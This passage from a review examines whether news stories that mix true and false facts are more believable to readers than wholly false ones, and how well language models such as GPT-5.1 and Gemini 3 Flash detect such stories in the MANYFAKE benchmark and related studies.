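Readers may believe mixed-truth text more than wholly false text in some conditions, but nobody seems to have shown this for news stories like those in MANYFAKE. Wang and colleagues call fake stories that hide falsehoods in accurate reporting "more persuasive", but they didn't ask readers how much they believed the articles. They cite the Penn State competition, in which people recognised about 60% of the fake stories. However, that figure is an average over every strategy, including wholly invented stories, and the results for fact distortion alone weakly suggest the opposite.

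The claim is also ambiguous. It could mean that readers find a mixed-truth story more believable as a whole, or that the true parts make them more likely to believe the false part. Suppose a reader rates the story about ten corroded piers 4 out of 5 for accuracy and the story about the casino company 1 out of 5. Those ratings are roughly right, because most of the bridge story is true. The reader is mistaken only if they believe that ten piers are corroded.

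A clean test would keep the false statement the same and change the text around it. One group would read the claim that ten piers had corroded in an otherwise true report, and another would read it in a report where the vote, the date and the closure were also invented. Both groups would then say whether they believed the claim. None of the available experiments does exactly this, but several are similar enough to be useful.

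### Why true facts might help a falsehood

The simplest proposed reason is that people accept what they read unless something makes them doubt it. *More than true or false* (Abendroth and Richter, 2026) partly supports this. In the study, 73 German students judged 56 claims, half of them false, about disputed subjects such as biofuels, alternative medicine and vegan diets for children. The students mistook false claims for true ones more often than the reverse, but their opinions strongly affected their judgments.

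| The claim and the student's opinion | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claim fits the opinion | 86% | 56% |
| Student has no clear opinion | 66% | 47% |
| Claim conflicts with the opinion | 58% | 37% |

When a claim conflicted with their opinion, students rejected 42% of the true claims and accepted 37% of the false ones, so they no longer leaned towards belief. Abendroth and Richter replicated their results with 226 people in a later experiment that accounted for what participants already knew about each claim.

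*FakeNewsLab* (Ruffo, 2021), a much larger study, found the opposite tendency. Its 7,298 volunteers marked 20 news items as true or false, and they recognised the false items more often than the true ones. Whether people lean towards belief therefore seems to depend on the material and the setting.

Even where readers tend to accept what they read by default, that tendency should help wholly false text too. Such readers would accept the secret sale of Alden's waterworks as readily as the ten piers. Mixed-truth text has an advantage only if its true details give readers fewer reasons to doubt it, or if they make it more credible.

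In *MegaFake*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2024) suggest how true details might make false text more credible. MegaFake is a large collection of machine-written news, including a type of article in which a model has merged a fake story with a real one on a similar subject. The explanation comes from cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when they face contradictory information and try to relieve the discomfort. If readers recognise some parts of an article as true and suspect that others are false, they may dismiss the suspicion and accept the whole article, particularly if the true parts are more prominent.

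But rejecting the whole article would relieve the discomfort just as well, and the theory doesn't predict which a reader will choose. It also applies only to readers who notice a conflict. Someone who has never seen the Alden inspection report has no reason to suspect the ten piers in particular. For small alterations, the MegaFake researchers suggest that people who skim the news judge an article by its professional appearance and apparent source and don't examine its details. Both explanations are plausible, but neither was tested on readers. The people who reviewed the MegaFake articles judged qualities such as fluency and toxicity, not whether they believed the articles.

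Familiarity might also make mixed-truth text more believable. People are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before, even when it is false, which psychologists call the truth effect. McLennan (2023), in *How do people assess the truth of partially-familiar claims*, tested whether the effect also occurs when only part of a statement is familiar. For example, someone who has read that the Nile flows northwards might later read that it is the longest river in Asia.

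In the first of three experiments, 292 people read 40 trivia claims and rated how interesting they were. After a ten-minute break, they judged 40 claims as true or false. Ten of these were exact repeats, ten were new, and twenty combined part of an earlier claim with something new. People judged the repeated claims true 25 percentage points more often than the new ones. They judged the partly familiar claims true slightly less often than the new ones.

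McLennan considered that people might still remember the original claims after ten minutes and so notice the change. In a second experiment, with 208 people, the break lasted almost three days. The advantage of repeated claims fell to 15 points, but partly familiar claims still had no significant advantage over new ones. A third experiment, also with 208 people, gave the same result. Partly familiar and new claims differed by about one point, though the margin of error allows for a benefit of up to about seven points.

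One explanation is that a statement feels true when its parts are connected in the reader's memory. Having read about the Nile makes the name familiar but doesn't connect it with Asia. Similarly, knowing the Mill Road bridge wouldn't make a claim about its ten corroded piers more credible. However, the experiments used single sentences in which the familiar part was only a fragment of an earlier claim. In a news story the true statements remain whole, and a reader who recognises them may trust the writer rather than any one sentence.

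### How much nine true statements say about the tenth

Under certain assumptions, it is reasonable to trust a writer more after confirming some of their statements. Suppose a reader has confirmed nine statements in a report and wants to know how likely the tenth is to be true. Let p be the chance that any one of the writer's statements is true. Before checking any statements, the reader knows nothing about the writer and so treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior.

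For a given p, the chance that nine statements are all true is p⁹, and the chance that ten are all true is p¹⁰. Averaged over every value of p, these come to 1/10 and 1/11. The chance that the tenth statement is true, given that the first nine were, is therefore

(1/11) ÷ (1/10) = 10/11 ≈ 91%

Before any checks it was 1/2. After n confirmed statements and no false ones, it is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

The calculation assumes that all ten statements are equally reliable. That is roughly right for a careless but honest reporter, whose mistakes could fall anywhere. But a deceiver chooses where to put the falsehood and can keep the statements that readers are likely to check true. In Alden, the date and the vote would appear in the council's minutes, while the number of corroded piers might appear only in an inspection report that few people open.

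Now suppose the reader thinks that one writer in twenty is a deceiver who always writes nine true statements and a false tenth. The other nineteen are as before, so they produce nine true statements in a row with a chance of 1/10. After nine confirmations, the chance that the writer isn't a deceiver is

0.95 × 0.1 ÷ (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 66%

and the chance that the tenth statement is true is 10/11 of that, or about 60%. A small suspicion of deceit has reduced the reader's confidence from 91% to 60%.

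If the reader instead assumes that honest writers get 99% of their statements right, the nine checks leave the chance that the tenth statement is true at about 94%, because honest writers and deceivers would both nearly always pass. The reader's trust then comes almost entirely from the belief that deceivers are rare.

People take a writer's motives into account when they know them. Handley-Miner, Pope and colleagues (2023), in *The intentions of information sources*, gave 509 Americans short descriptions of someone reporting a number. In one, a journalist learned that 463 people had attended a politician's rally and reported either 499 or 500. Some participants read that the journalist wanted to inform the public, and others that the journalist wanted to make the politician seem more popular. Participants knew the correct figure in every case, but across the descriptions they called a report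 false more often when its source meant to deceive. They were also more willing to accept round numbers as true than non-round numbers that were closer to the correct figure.

In an earlier study, the same researchers showed 672 Americans real scientific findings next to slanted news reports about them. The more a participant thought the news outlet meant to mislead, the less likely they were to judge its report true (correlation −0.56). This result doesn't establish which judgement influenced the other. Either way, readers of a site like DC Weekly rarely know the writer's motives.

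### Small and large falsehoods in chatbot answers

The most direct support for the claim comes from *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with 419 Americans. Each saw 18 answers to general questions, all written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from before GPT-4. Six answers were genuine, six contained a minor falsehood and six contained a major one.

One question was what colour the sun appears from space. The genuine answer was white. The answer with a minor falsehood was pale violet, and the one with a major falsehood was brilliant neon green, with the added claim that the colour was a closely guarded secret of space agencies. Participants rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For about half of them (212 people), every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people,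 places or facts.

| Type of answer | Average rating without warning | Average rating with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Minor falsehood | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Major falsehood | 2.56 | 2.30 |

Without a warning, people rated the answers with minor falsehoods 0.73 points higher than those with major ones. They detected 25% of the answers with minor falsehoods and 48% of those with major ones. But they rated genuine answers a further 0.69 points higher than the answers with minor falsehoods, so on average they didn't mistake one for the other.

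Nahar and colleagues made both their minor and major false answers by adding fabrications to genuine ones, so they didn't compare mixed-truth text with wholly false text. People noticed the major falsehoods more, which isn't surprising, because the researchers designed those to be substantial and noticeable and the minor ones to be hard to spot at once. A wholly false story can also be plausible; an invented report that a town sold its waterworks sounds less strange than a claim that the sun is neon green.

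This seems to matter, because readers of the health articles that Sun and colleagues tested spotted small changes more often than a completely changed theme. That study was tiny, but together the two results suggest that people react to what looks odd, and how odd a text looks doesn't necessarily depend on how much of it is false.

Unlike Ruffo's volunteers, the participants recognised genuine answers better than false ones. Nahar and colleagues think their choice of topics may explain this, because they avoided politics and other divisive topics, on which people already have opinions. The result may not apply to political news. The participants were also better educated and more used to technology than the general population, and they judged short answers that resembled ChatGPT's, not articles.

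The warning made people slightly more discerning, not just more suspicious, because it lowered their ratings of false answers but not of genuine ones. Ratings fell by 0.26 points for major falsehoods but only 0.16 for minor ones, and the share of minor falsehoods that people detected rose only from 25% to 32%. A general warning like this tells readers to be careful but doesn't give them the knowledge to recognize a specific error, such as a claim that the sun is pale violet.

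The warning also had little effect on how people reacted to the answers. Warned participants pressed "dislike" more often on false answers, but they were no less likely to press "like" or "share". Across both groups, people chose to share about 12% of the answers with minor falsehoods and 11% of those with major ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. They shared genuine answers only slightly more often, at 15%. If minor falsehoods are more believable, that doesn't seem to have made people noticeably more willing to share them.

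### Posts that open with a true statement

The order of true and false statements may matter more than the mixture itself. For *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability*, Barchetti, Neybert and colleagues (2022) wrote social media posts that joined two statements with "therefore". One post began with the true statement that sustainable practices may be costly for businesses and concluded that sustainability means putting the environment before people, which the researchers classed as false. Other posts reversed the order or used two true or two false statements.

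In the first experiment, 287 people each read one post and rated how truthful and how honest it was on a seven-point scale. They then saw the post again with a correction written on it, answered some questions about themselves, and rated the original post a second time. The averages of the two ratings were as follows.

| Opening statement | Conclusion | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
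| True | True | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| True | False | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| False | True | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| False | False | 4.0 | 3.6 |

People believed a post more when it opened with a true statement, whether the next statement was true or false. Posts with a true opening and a false conclusion scored a full point higher than posts with two false statements, and did not differ significantly from posts with two true statements. Posts with a false opening and a true conclusion scored almost no higher than wholly false ones.

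This is better evidence than a simple comparison of mixed and false posts would be, because the order would not have mattered if people had just been averaging their views of the two statements. Barchetti and colleagues suggest that a true opening makes the writer seem credible and puts readers in a mood to agree, while a false one makes them reject what follows, but they say they did not test this explanation. Separate evidence that a claim can gain credibility from what accompanies it comes from *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, in which Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen (2026) found that appeals to experts raised agreement with false climate claims relative to true ones.

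If the effect holds for longer texts, it would make contextual fabrication more believable, because the true event often comes first. The invented story about Helen Marsh opens with the real vote in Alden, and a reader who recognised the vote would be more inclined to believe that she was dismissed. But for the posts, Barchetti and colleagues first had 383 students rate 61 statements, then used those that people generally judged correctly. Many readers could therefore already recognise the false conclusions as false, whereas readers outside the Alden council would not know whether an engineer called Helen Marsh had worked there.

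The second experiment, which had 425 participants and used statements about genetically modified crops, limits the finding further. The researchers also measured how readily each person found meaning in impressive-sounding nonsense, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". At first, only people with low scores on this scale showed the effect of order, rating posts with a true opening at 3.1 to 3.3 and posts with a false opening at 2.2 to 2.4. People with medium and high scores believed all four kinds of post about equally.

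This fits the researchers' prediction that less credulous people would be the ones affected by whether the opening is true. A reader has to notice whether it is true to be influenced by it, and someone who accepts everything believes a half-true post and a wholly false one equally.

In both experiments, the correction was a rebuttal written onto the post itself, so that seeing the post again would remind readers of it. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 0.8 points for posts with two true statements and by 0.4 points for each other kind, but readers still believed posts with a true opening about a point more than those with a false one. The researchers defend the drop for posts with two true statements by arguing that these also contained an error, because "therefore" wrongly linked two unrelated statements. Readers might still doubt the true statements as well as the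 link.

In the second experiment, the correction made people with high scores more sensitive to whether a post's opening was true. Before it, they had believed all the posts equally. Afterwards, they rated posts with a true opening at about 3.5 and posts with a false opening at 2.7. The correction may therefore have helped them recognise a false opening, but left them more likely to believe a false conclusion when it followed a true opening.

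Everyone in the two experiments saw a correction, so no group rated the post twice without one. This makes it hard to say how much of the drop in ratings came from the correction and how much from answering the same questions again. The second rating came within minutes, so the results don't show whether the correction's effect would last.

### The Penn State competition

The competition that produced MANYFAKE's strategies is the closest available test of AI-written news. The 110 entrants, all students or staff, submitted 252 fake stories, 63 of them with pictures. They had to explain why each story was false. A panel of experts gave prizes of $500, $300 and $200 for the most persuasive and effective entries.

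Another 84 people then judged 18 stories each, nine fake and nine real, without using the internet. Three people judged each fake story. The real stories came from a pool of 35 published by outlets such as *The New York Times* and CNN. The organisers had picked unusual stories so that people couldn't just rely on remembering the news. The four most accurate judges won $50 each.

Human judges and GPT-4o both recognised about 60% of the fake stories, but GPT-4o was 68% better at recognising the real ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap partly to GPT-4o's training on published news and partly to the judges' suspicion. The judges knew they were looking for fakes and often called real stories fake too, so their score on the fake stories overstates how well they could tell the two apart.

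Adding pictures made no consistent difference. The subject mattered more, at least for GPT-4o. It recognised only 29% of the fake local news, possibly because local events rarely appear in a model's training data, while people recognised 67%.

For the comparison of strategies, Wang and colleagues used only stories without pictures. The number of stories in each group follows from the percentages.

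| Main strategy | Stories | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 59 | 67.8% | 62.7% | 74.6% |
| False statement expansion | 70 | 65.7% | 68.6% | 72.9% |
| Fact-driven distortion | 17 | 70.6% | 47.1% | 64.7% |
| Style imitation | 40 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 57.5% |

People caught 12 of the 17 fact-driven distortions (70.6%), a higher share than in any other group and the opposite of what the claim predicts. But with so few stories, one more miss would have lowered the figure to 64.7%, almost the same as the 65.1% for the other three groups combined. A standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 47% to 87%, so the result is compatible with fact distortion being considerably harder or considerably easier to spot than the rest.

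GPT-4o caught eight of the 17, four fewer than people did. This difference is also small, but the model did better on stories that were invented outright or built on a false claim, which fits the claim about mixed-truth text. A strategy that works against a language model may therefore not work against people, so the low detection rates for fact distortion in MANYFAKE can't replace a test of readers.

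The entrants chose their own strategies, which further weakens the comparison. Those who started from true facts may have been less skilled or may have picked subjects that were easier to judge. Because of the warning, all the judges also expected fakes, so a habit of believing by default had little chance to affect them. If mixed-truth stories gain their advantage from unsuspecting readers, the competition would not have shown it.

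Stories that an entrant had revised by hand, for example to correct an unnatural phrase or an unlikely name, fooled people most. People recognised only five of these 13 stories, while GPT-4o recognised ten. The numbers are again small, but they fit the idea that readers respond to details that seem out of place. A wholly invented story with no such details could deceive them as effectively as a partly true one.

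### Lies embedded in true accounts

An experiment with fiction provides some evidence that people pick up false details from an otherwise sound text. Abendroth and Richter describe how Fazio and colleagues asked people simple questions, such as which ocean is the largest. Two weeks later, they read stories containing plausible mistakes about the same facts and answered the questions again. Some people who had known the right answer before now gave the wrong one from the story. Knowing a fact therefore doesn't fully protect a reader, but the experiment doesn't show whether the mistakes would have done less harm in a story full of other errors.

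Reading more text doesn't necessarily help people spot a falsehood. In Ruffo's study, people who saw a whole article were no more accurate overall than those who saw only its headline. An article gives readers more details to doubt, but also more that seem to support the headline. Greer and colleagues added a one-sentence explanation to false COVID-19 statements and found that it made very little difference to belief.

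In research on lying, a closer counterpart to mixed-truth text is the embedded lie, a false detail in an otherwise truthful account. According to *Cues to deception*, most liars do this instead of inventing a complete story. One convicted murderer, for example, described the morning truthfully and lied only about the afternoon. The researchers thought it plausible that total falsehoods would contain more signs of deception than embedded lies, but they knew of no earlier study comparing the two.

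People could choose to embed lies in a mostly true account simply because it is easier to remember and repeat under questioning, so the popularity of embedded lies doesn't prove that listeners find them more convincing. Ease of recall matters to a suspect in an interview but hardly matters to someone publishing an article, who doesn't have to repeat it from memory.

A newer collection could help separate these explanations. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) presents 2,084 accounts of events in people's own lives, some truthful and some with embedded lies. It marks each lie and records how deceptive it is and how central it is to the account. The researchers built the collection mainly for computer analysis, such as predicting where the lies are in an account. If readers also rated the marked sentences for truth, the collection could show whether they are more likely to believe lies about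 minor details than lies central to the account.

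## How well language models detect each kind of distortion

The main evidence on whether language models can detect fact distortion comes from MANYFAKE. Wang and colleagues tested nine models on its 6,798 articles, four small ones that anyone can download and five commercial ones. Each model received only an article's headline and text, without web search. It had to answer 1 if the article was more likely to be fake and 0 if not, with no option for "unsure".

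The team had people check a sample of the articles and also ran a program to measure each article's length, sentence length, readability and repetitiveness. Lengths clustered around 450 words, and the program found no obvious irregularities. These measures can catch garbled text, but they can't show whether an article contains the distortion it was supposed to.

### Results for the six routes

Qwen3-4B reworked a single version for each of the 3,390 articles in the first half of the benchmark, and chose among three versions for each of the 3,408 in the second. The recall figures here are for the first half, which has 565 articles from each route.

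| Model | Minor misrepresentation | Fact mismatch | Contextual fabrication | Style imitation | Direct prompting | False statement expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.6% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 12.4% | 10.4% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 18.6% | 15.4% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 18.6% | 22.7% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 48.5% | 50.1% | 59.6% | 61.6% | 73.5% | 86.7% |
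| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 51.7% | 47.3% | 56.5% | 63.7% | 67.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal thinking | 55.2% | 57.5% | 66.5% | 66.9% | 81.9% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, medium thinking | 66.0% | 65.8% | 78.1% | 74.9% | 91.5% | 94.7% |

GPT-4o flagged nine or ten of the 565 articles for each kind of fact distortion, and its recall was also below 3% in the second half. Apart from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, no model flagged more than 7% of any kind. Gemini 3 Flash did best when it could work through an article before answering, but it missed about a third of the minor misrepresentations and fact mismatches. In the second half, its recall was 60.7% for minor misrepresentation, 63.2% for fact mismatch and 70.3% for contextual fabrication, compared with 95.4% for expanded false statements.

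With 565 articles, a rate near 66% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Gemini's results for minor misrepresentation and fact mismatch differ by one article. Gemini did better on contextual fabrication, by too much to be chance, but GPT-5.1 with reasoning had a much smaller advantage on that kind in the first half and none in the second. The ranking of the three kinds is therefore less certain than the gap between all of them and expanded false statements.

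Wang and colleagues conclude that the best models already detect nearly all wholly false stories, and that progress now depends on detecting stories that mix true and false facts. Gemini 3 Flash's results fit this conclusion on two of the three other routes. But it caught only 74.9% of the style imitations, a lower share than of the contextual fabrications, although a style imitation is supposed to be a new and false story. GPT-5.1 with reasoning missed almost a third of the stories that a model had invented from only a topic. Adding true facts seems to make a false story harder to detect, but models also miss some wholly false ones.

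### What the models may have remembered

Some of the gap between routes may come from what models memorised in training. An article that expands a false Snopes claim repeats a rumour that Snopes has debunked, and the debunking may be in a model's training data. To reject the story about the Three Stooges at the Super Bowl, the model would only need to recall that the performance never happened. Fact distortion starts from a claim that Snopes has confirmed, so the same kind of recall would make the article seem more credible.

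This would explain why eight of the nine models detected expanded false statements more often than stories invented from a bare topic, which no fact-checker had examined. The results by subject also suggest that memory matters. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash did better on AI and technology than on public health, and GPT-5.1 was fairly weak on local news, as GPT-4o had been in the Penn State competition. A story about the bridge in Alden would probably be among the harder ones to detect.

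Testing models on new events can limit how much they rely on memory. In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) plan to write new claims every month, and began with 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025. They also copy each claim and its evidence, replacing the names with fictional ones. A model that reasons from the evidence should give the same verdict on both versions, so a changed verdict suggests that the model relied on what it knew about the names.

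The best of 22 models scored 72.4%. About a third of the claims were real, a third fake and a third ambiguous, so a model that always answered "fake" would score about 33%. The models judged single claims and received dated evidence, so their scores don't show how well they would do on MANYFAKE.

Xu and colleagues also let models answer "ambiguous". When the evidence stopped three days before the event, this was the right answer for 84% of the claims, and the more capable models often gave it. A model that always answered "ambiguous" would also have done well, so high scores at that stage need careful interpretation. MANYFAKE has no such option, so a model that can't tell whether an article is true has to answer "real" or "fake", and GPT-4o seems to have chosen "real" nearly every time.

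### More reasoning helped Gemini but not always GPT-5.1

Wang and colleagues ran two of the models with little or no reasoning, then again with a medium amount. Recall changed as follows, in percentage points.

| Route | Gemini 3 Flash, first half | Gemini 3 Flash, second half | GPT-5.1, first half | GPT-5.1, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor misrepresentation | +10.8 | +11.8 | +3.2 | +5.3 |
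| Fact mismatch | +8.3 | +7.4 | −2.8 | −3.2 |
| Contextual fabrication | +11.5 | +13.2 | −3.2 | −4.6 |
| Style imitation | +8.0 | +13.2 | +2.1 | +1.6 |
| Direct prompting | +9.6 | +11.3 | −6.0 | −6.2 |
| False statement expansion | +3.0 | +2.8 | +0.9 | +0.2 |

Reasoning lowered GPT-5.1's recall on three of the six routes, including stories invented from a bare topic. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' claim that reasoning raises accuracy, mainly on stories whose core claim is entirely false. Whether Gemini's results support the claim depends on the measure. Its recall rose more for minor misrepresentation and contextual fabrication than for expanded false statements, where it had little room to improve. But reasoning reduced Gemini's first-half misses by 53% on invented stories and 36% on expanded false statements, compared with only 24% on minor misrepresentations and 20% on fact mismatches.

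GPT-5.1's losses on fact mismatch and contextual fabrication were small, at 16 and 18 articles in the first half, but they recurred in the second half, so chance is a less likely explanation. Reasoning may have made the model less likely to call an article fake unless it could identify a contradiction. This would fit the changes in recall, which rose slightly on the routes that use a changed number or a debunked rumour, since these may contradict something the model has learned, and fell on those that use an invented engineer or a wholly made-up event, which usually contradict nothing.

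If this is right, reasoning should also have made GPT-5.1 less likely to flag real articles, which could make it a better detector overall. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, and Gemini shows no such pattern.

### Which cues went with right and wrong verdicts

To find out what influenced the best detector, Wang and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash's summaries of its reasoning. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash pick the three most important reasons in each summary and sort them into seven categories: timeline, people and organisations, sources, facts, style, context and structure.

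When Gemini 3 Flash was right, its reasons were mostly factual inconsistencies and incorrect people or organisations. When it was wrong, context and factual claims were more prominent. Wang and colleagues infer from this that models need to reason better about context and about small distortions outside the central claim.

The comparison is hard to interpret because every article in the benchmark counts as fake. Every right verdict was therefore "fake" and every wrong one "real", so the researchers were comparing reasons for suspicion with reasons for trust. In a missed article about Alden, "facts" might mean that the vote and the date seemed plausible, while in a detected one it might mean that ten corroded piers seemed implausible. Adding real articles that the model correctly judged to be real would help to separate good reasons for trust from bad ones.

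A correct verdict also doesn't prove that the model found the distortion. It could flag the Alden story because a quotation sounded artificial, without noticing that the number of piers was wrong, and the benchmark would still count the verdict as correct. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) compares models' reasoning about scientific claims with that of human fact-checkers. On ten recent false claims, three models called most of them incorrect, but 65% of GPT-5's reasoning matched the fact-checkers', compared with 28% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 12% for Qwen3-32B. Different reasoning isn't necessarily bad, since most of it in the main test passed the study's checks for relevance and sufficiency.

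### How often would the models flag real news?

Because MANYFAKE contains no real news articles, recall alone can't show whether a model detects fake news well or labels most articles fake. Gemini's 66% recall would be no better than guessing if it also flagged 66% of real news. GPT-4o's 2% could mean that it can't detect the distortions at all, or just that it labels an article fake only when the evidence is very strong.

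*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) reports the false positive rates of similar models. The test used real articles from GossipCop, a collection of mostly celebrity news, and the models again judged the text alone.

| Model | 1,421 entertainment articles | 379 hard news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
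| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |

Differences of this size matter when most news is real. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 articles are distorted. A detector with a recall of 66% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 33 distorted articles and about ten real ones, so more than 75% of its warnings would be correct. A detector with a recall of 52% and a false positive rate of 12% would flag 26 distorted articles and 114 real ones, so less than 20% of its warnings would be correct.

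These rates may not apply to MANYFAKE. The GossipCop articles are years old, so the models may have learned about the events in training. A true report about a recent event or a small town could look more suspicious to them. Lai also used a different prompt and tested GPT-5.2, not GPT-5.1. Still, Gemini 3 Flash probably detects real signs of distortion in the distorted articles, while part of GPT-5.1's recall could come from a general tendency to label articles fake.

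Lai also looked at why models flagged real articles. In 35 of 85 sampled errors by DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2, the model treated an event in someone's private life as impossible to verify. A model that does this might well flag the contextual fabrication about Helen Marsh, because nobody outside the council could confirm her dismissal. But it would be just as likely to flag a true report about an engineer who lost her job for giving a warning.

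DeepSeek-V3.2 also gave different verdicts when the same request was repeated. When Lai resubmitted the 249 entertainment articles that the model had wrongly flagged, it cleared 94 of them. This probably overstates how unstable its verdicts are in general, because all 249 were errors and many were presumably borderline. It is still a reason to be cautious about changes of a few points, such as GPT-5.1's losses with reasoning.

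### Articles that may contain nothing false

MANYFAKE labels articles by how they were made, so some "fake" ones may contain nothing false. If an article was meant to distort the Alden closure but got every detail right, a detector that classified it as real would be correct but marked wrong.

It is possible to work out how many such articles would be needed to explain the results. Suppose that a share s of the minor misrepresentations contain nothing false, and that Gemini 3 Flash correctly cleared all of them. Its recall on the rest would then be

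66.0% ÷ (1 − s)

If s were 10%, its actual recall would be 73%. s would have to be about 30% for that recall to reach the 94.7% for expanded false statements.

That seems too high. In the sample that the two researchers read, only about 4% of the articles left after filtering were neither clearly true nor clearly false. But they read the articles before Qwen3-4B revised them, and the revision could have changed the facts again. The 4% is also an average over all six routes, and fact mismatch is probably the most likely to produce an article with no false statement. Faulty labels may therefore account for some of the misses, but probably not for most of the gap.

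Asking a model whether an article is real or fake news causes a related problem. If the only error in an Alden report is a vote of 6 to 3 instead of 7 to 2, the model could notice it and still reasonably decide that the article is more likely to be real than fake. A question about whether the article contains any false statement would have a clearer answer.

Wang and colleagues consider their checks good enough for a large-scale comparison, despite some doubtful cases. They defend using artificial articles by arguing that the strategies behind real fake news are often implicit and hard to measure, whereas a controlled process isolates them. They say they tested only text so that they could measure the effect of language alone. They don't list the lack of real articles as a limitation.

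The missing false positive rate doesn't undermine the finding that the model catches fewer distorted facts than expanded false claims, because the model presumably applies the same standard to all six routes. But without that rate, no one can use the 66% to predict how the model would perform on a news site.

### Earlier tests on merged articles

Detectors already had trouble with mixed-truth articles when Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to produce three sets of fake news for *Disinformation Detection*. The first contained 23,278 lightly reworded versions of existing fake stories. The second contained 1,000 articles that each merged a true story with a fake one. For the third, ChatGPT kept the people, places and times of true stories but moved them into an invented event connected with the 2028 American presidential election.

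The researchers tested GPT-4 and RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model trained to recognise fake news. They had GPT-4 list the people, places, times and events in an article, assess whether the events were factual and how all these details fitted together, and then decide whether the article contained misleading information. GPT-4 answered yes or no in one version and gave a score from 1 to 100 in another. The detectors missed the following shares of the fake articles.

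| Test material | RoBERTa | GPT-4, yes or no | GPT-4, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded fake stories | 1.2% | 13.2% | 4.7% |
| Merged true and fake stories | 15.4% | 18.3% | 11.9% |
| True stories moved into an invented event | 77.9% | 27.4% | 22.2% |

Judging by the counts, the 77.9% is probably the share of stories in the third set for which RoBERTa missed at least one version. ChatGPT wrote each story in three versions, in the style of CNN, Fox News and Reuters, and RoBERTa missed 52.5%, 50.8% and 66.4% of them respectively. Its miss rate for all the articles together can't be higher than the highest of these. It seems to have missed about 57% of the individual articles, which is still far more than in the other two sets.

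The merged articles may have been easier to detect than most text that mixes truth and falsehood, because ChatGPT sometimes just joined the two stories with "Meanwhile". RoBERTa's good results on ordinary fake news may also be partly due to a flaw in the dataset used for the test. According to *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), "(Reuters)" appears in 99.21% of the dataset's real articles and 0.04% of its fake ones. A classifier trained on this dataset could learn to treat the agency's name as a sign that an article is real, and would then flag true articles that lacked it. Jiang and colleagues scored only fake articles, so their results can't show whether a detector wrongly flags true ones.

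The better version of GPT-4 caught 88% of the merged articles, whereas GPT-4o, a later model, caught less than 3% of each kind of fact distortion in MANYFAKE. The two studies used different articles and asked different questions, which probably explains the gap better than a decline in OpenAI's models. Jiang and colleagues asked whether an article contained any misleading information, so one false detail was enough for a yes. Wang and colleagues asked whether the article as a whole was more likely to be fake. Jiang and colleagues also told GPT-4 to examine the events first, and when they removed that instruction, it missed 59.1% of the merged articles.

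### Newer models and models with web search

There seems to be no published test of the leading models of late 2026 on whole mixed-truth articles. In a related test, Yi asked five models to name how fact-checked claims mislead, without showing them the fact-checks. The newest of the five were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and their F1 scores by category were as follows.

| How the claim misleads | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
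|---|---|---|
| Fabrication or alteration | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Wrong context | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Omission | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Misattribution | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Exaggeration | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Unsupported inference | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Not misleading | 0.18 | 0.39 |

Both models recognised exaggeration, which often shows in the wording of a claim, better than omission or a wrong context. Claude Fable 5 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in every category, although GPT-5.6 Sol might have had an advantage because it helped prepare the reference answers, which people then checked.

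The low scores for claims that aren't misleading make the models look worse than they are, because the collection contains only 63 such claims. A model that recognised all 63 but wrongly labelled 5% of the roughly 2,050 misleading claims as not misleading would have a precision of 38% and an F1 of 0.55. Yi's test can't show how much better these models would do than Gemini 3 Flash on MANYFAKE, because it involves naming how a single claim misleads rather than deciding whether an article is fake.

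For models with web search, the closest test is by Huang and colleagues, who had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look up the claims in AI-written articles. For four of the seven ways of producing the articles, the model found support for 72% to 83% of the claims in misleading rewrites of real news, compared with 10% to 53% in articles invented from a topic. It found support for about 96% of the claims in the real articles behind those rewrites. The model didn't label whole articles as true or false, so the test doesn't measure recall for a detector with web search.

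## Why writing style and AI authorship do not reveal falsehood

A detector that can't look anything up has only the text and what it learned in training. Many therefore rely on signals that often accompany falsehood. One is writing style, on the theory that false news reads differently from true news. Another is AI authorship, on the theory that a machine-written article is likely to be fake. Both can work well on a particular collection of articles, but neither would distinguish a true report that two piers in Alden are corroded from a false report that ten are.

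The idea that style can reveal falsehood comes from research on people, who tend to choose different words when they lie. Disreputable outlets also favour sensational language. A language model's style need not change when it writes something false, and the model may not even detect the falsehood.

### True and false sentences from the same model

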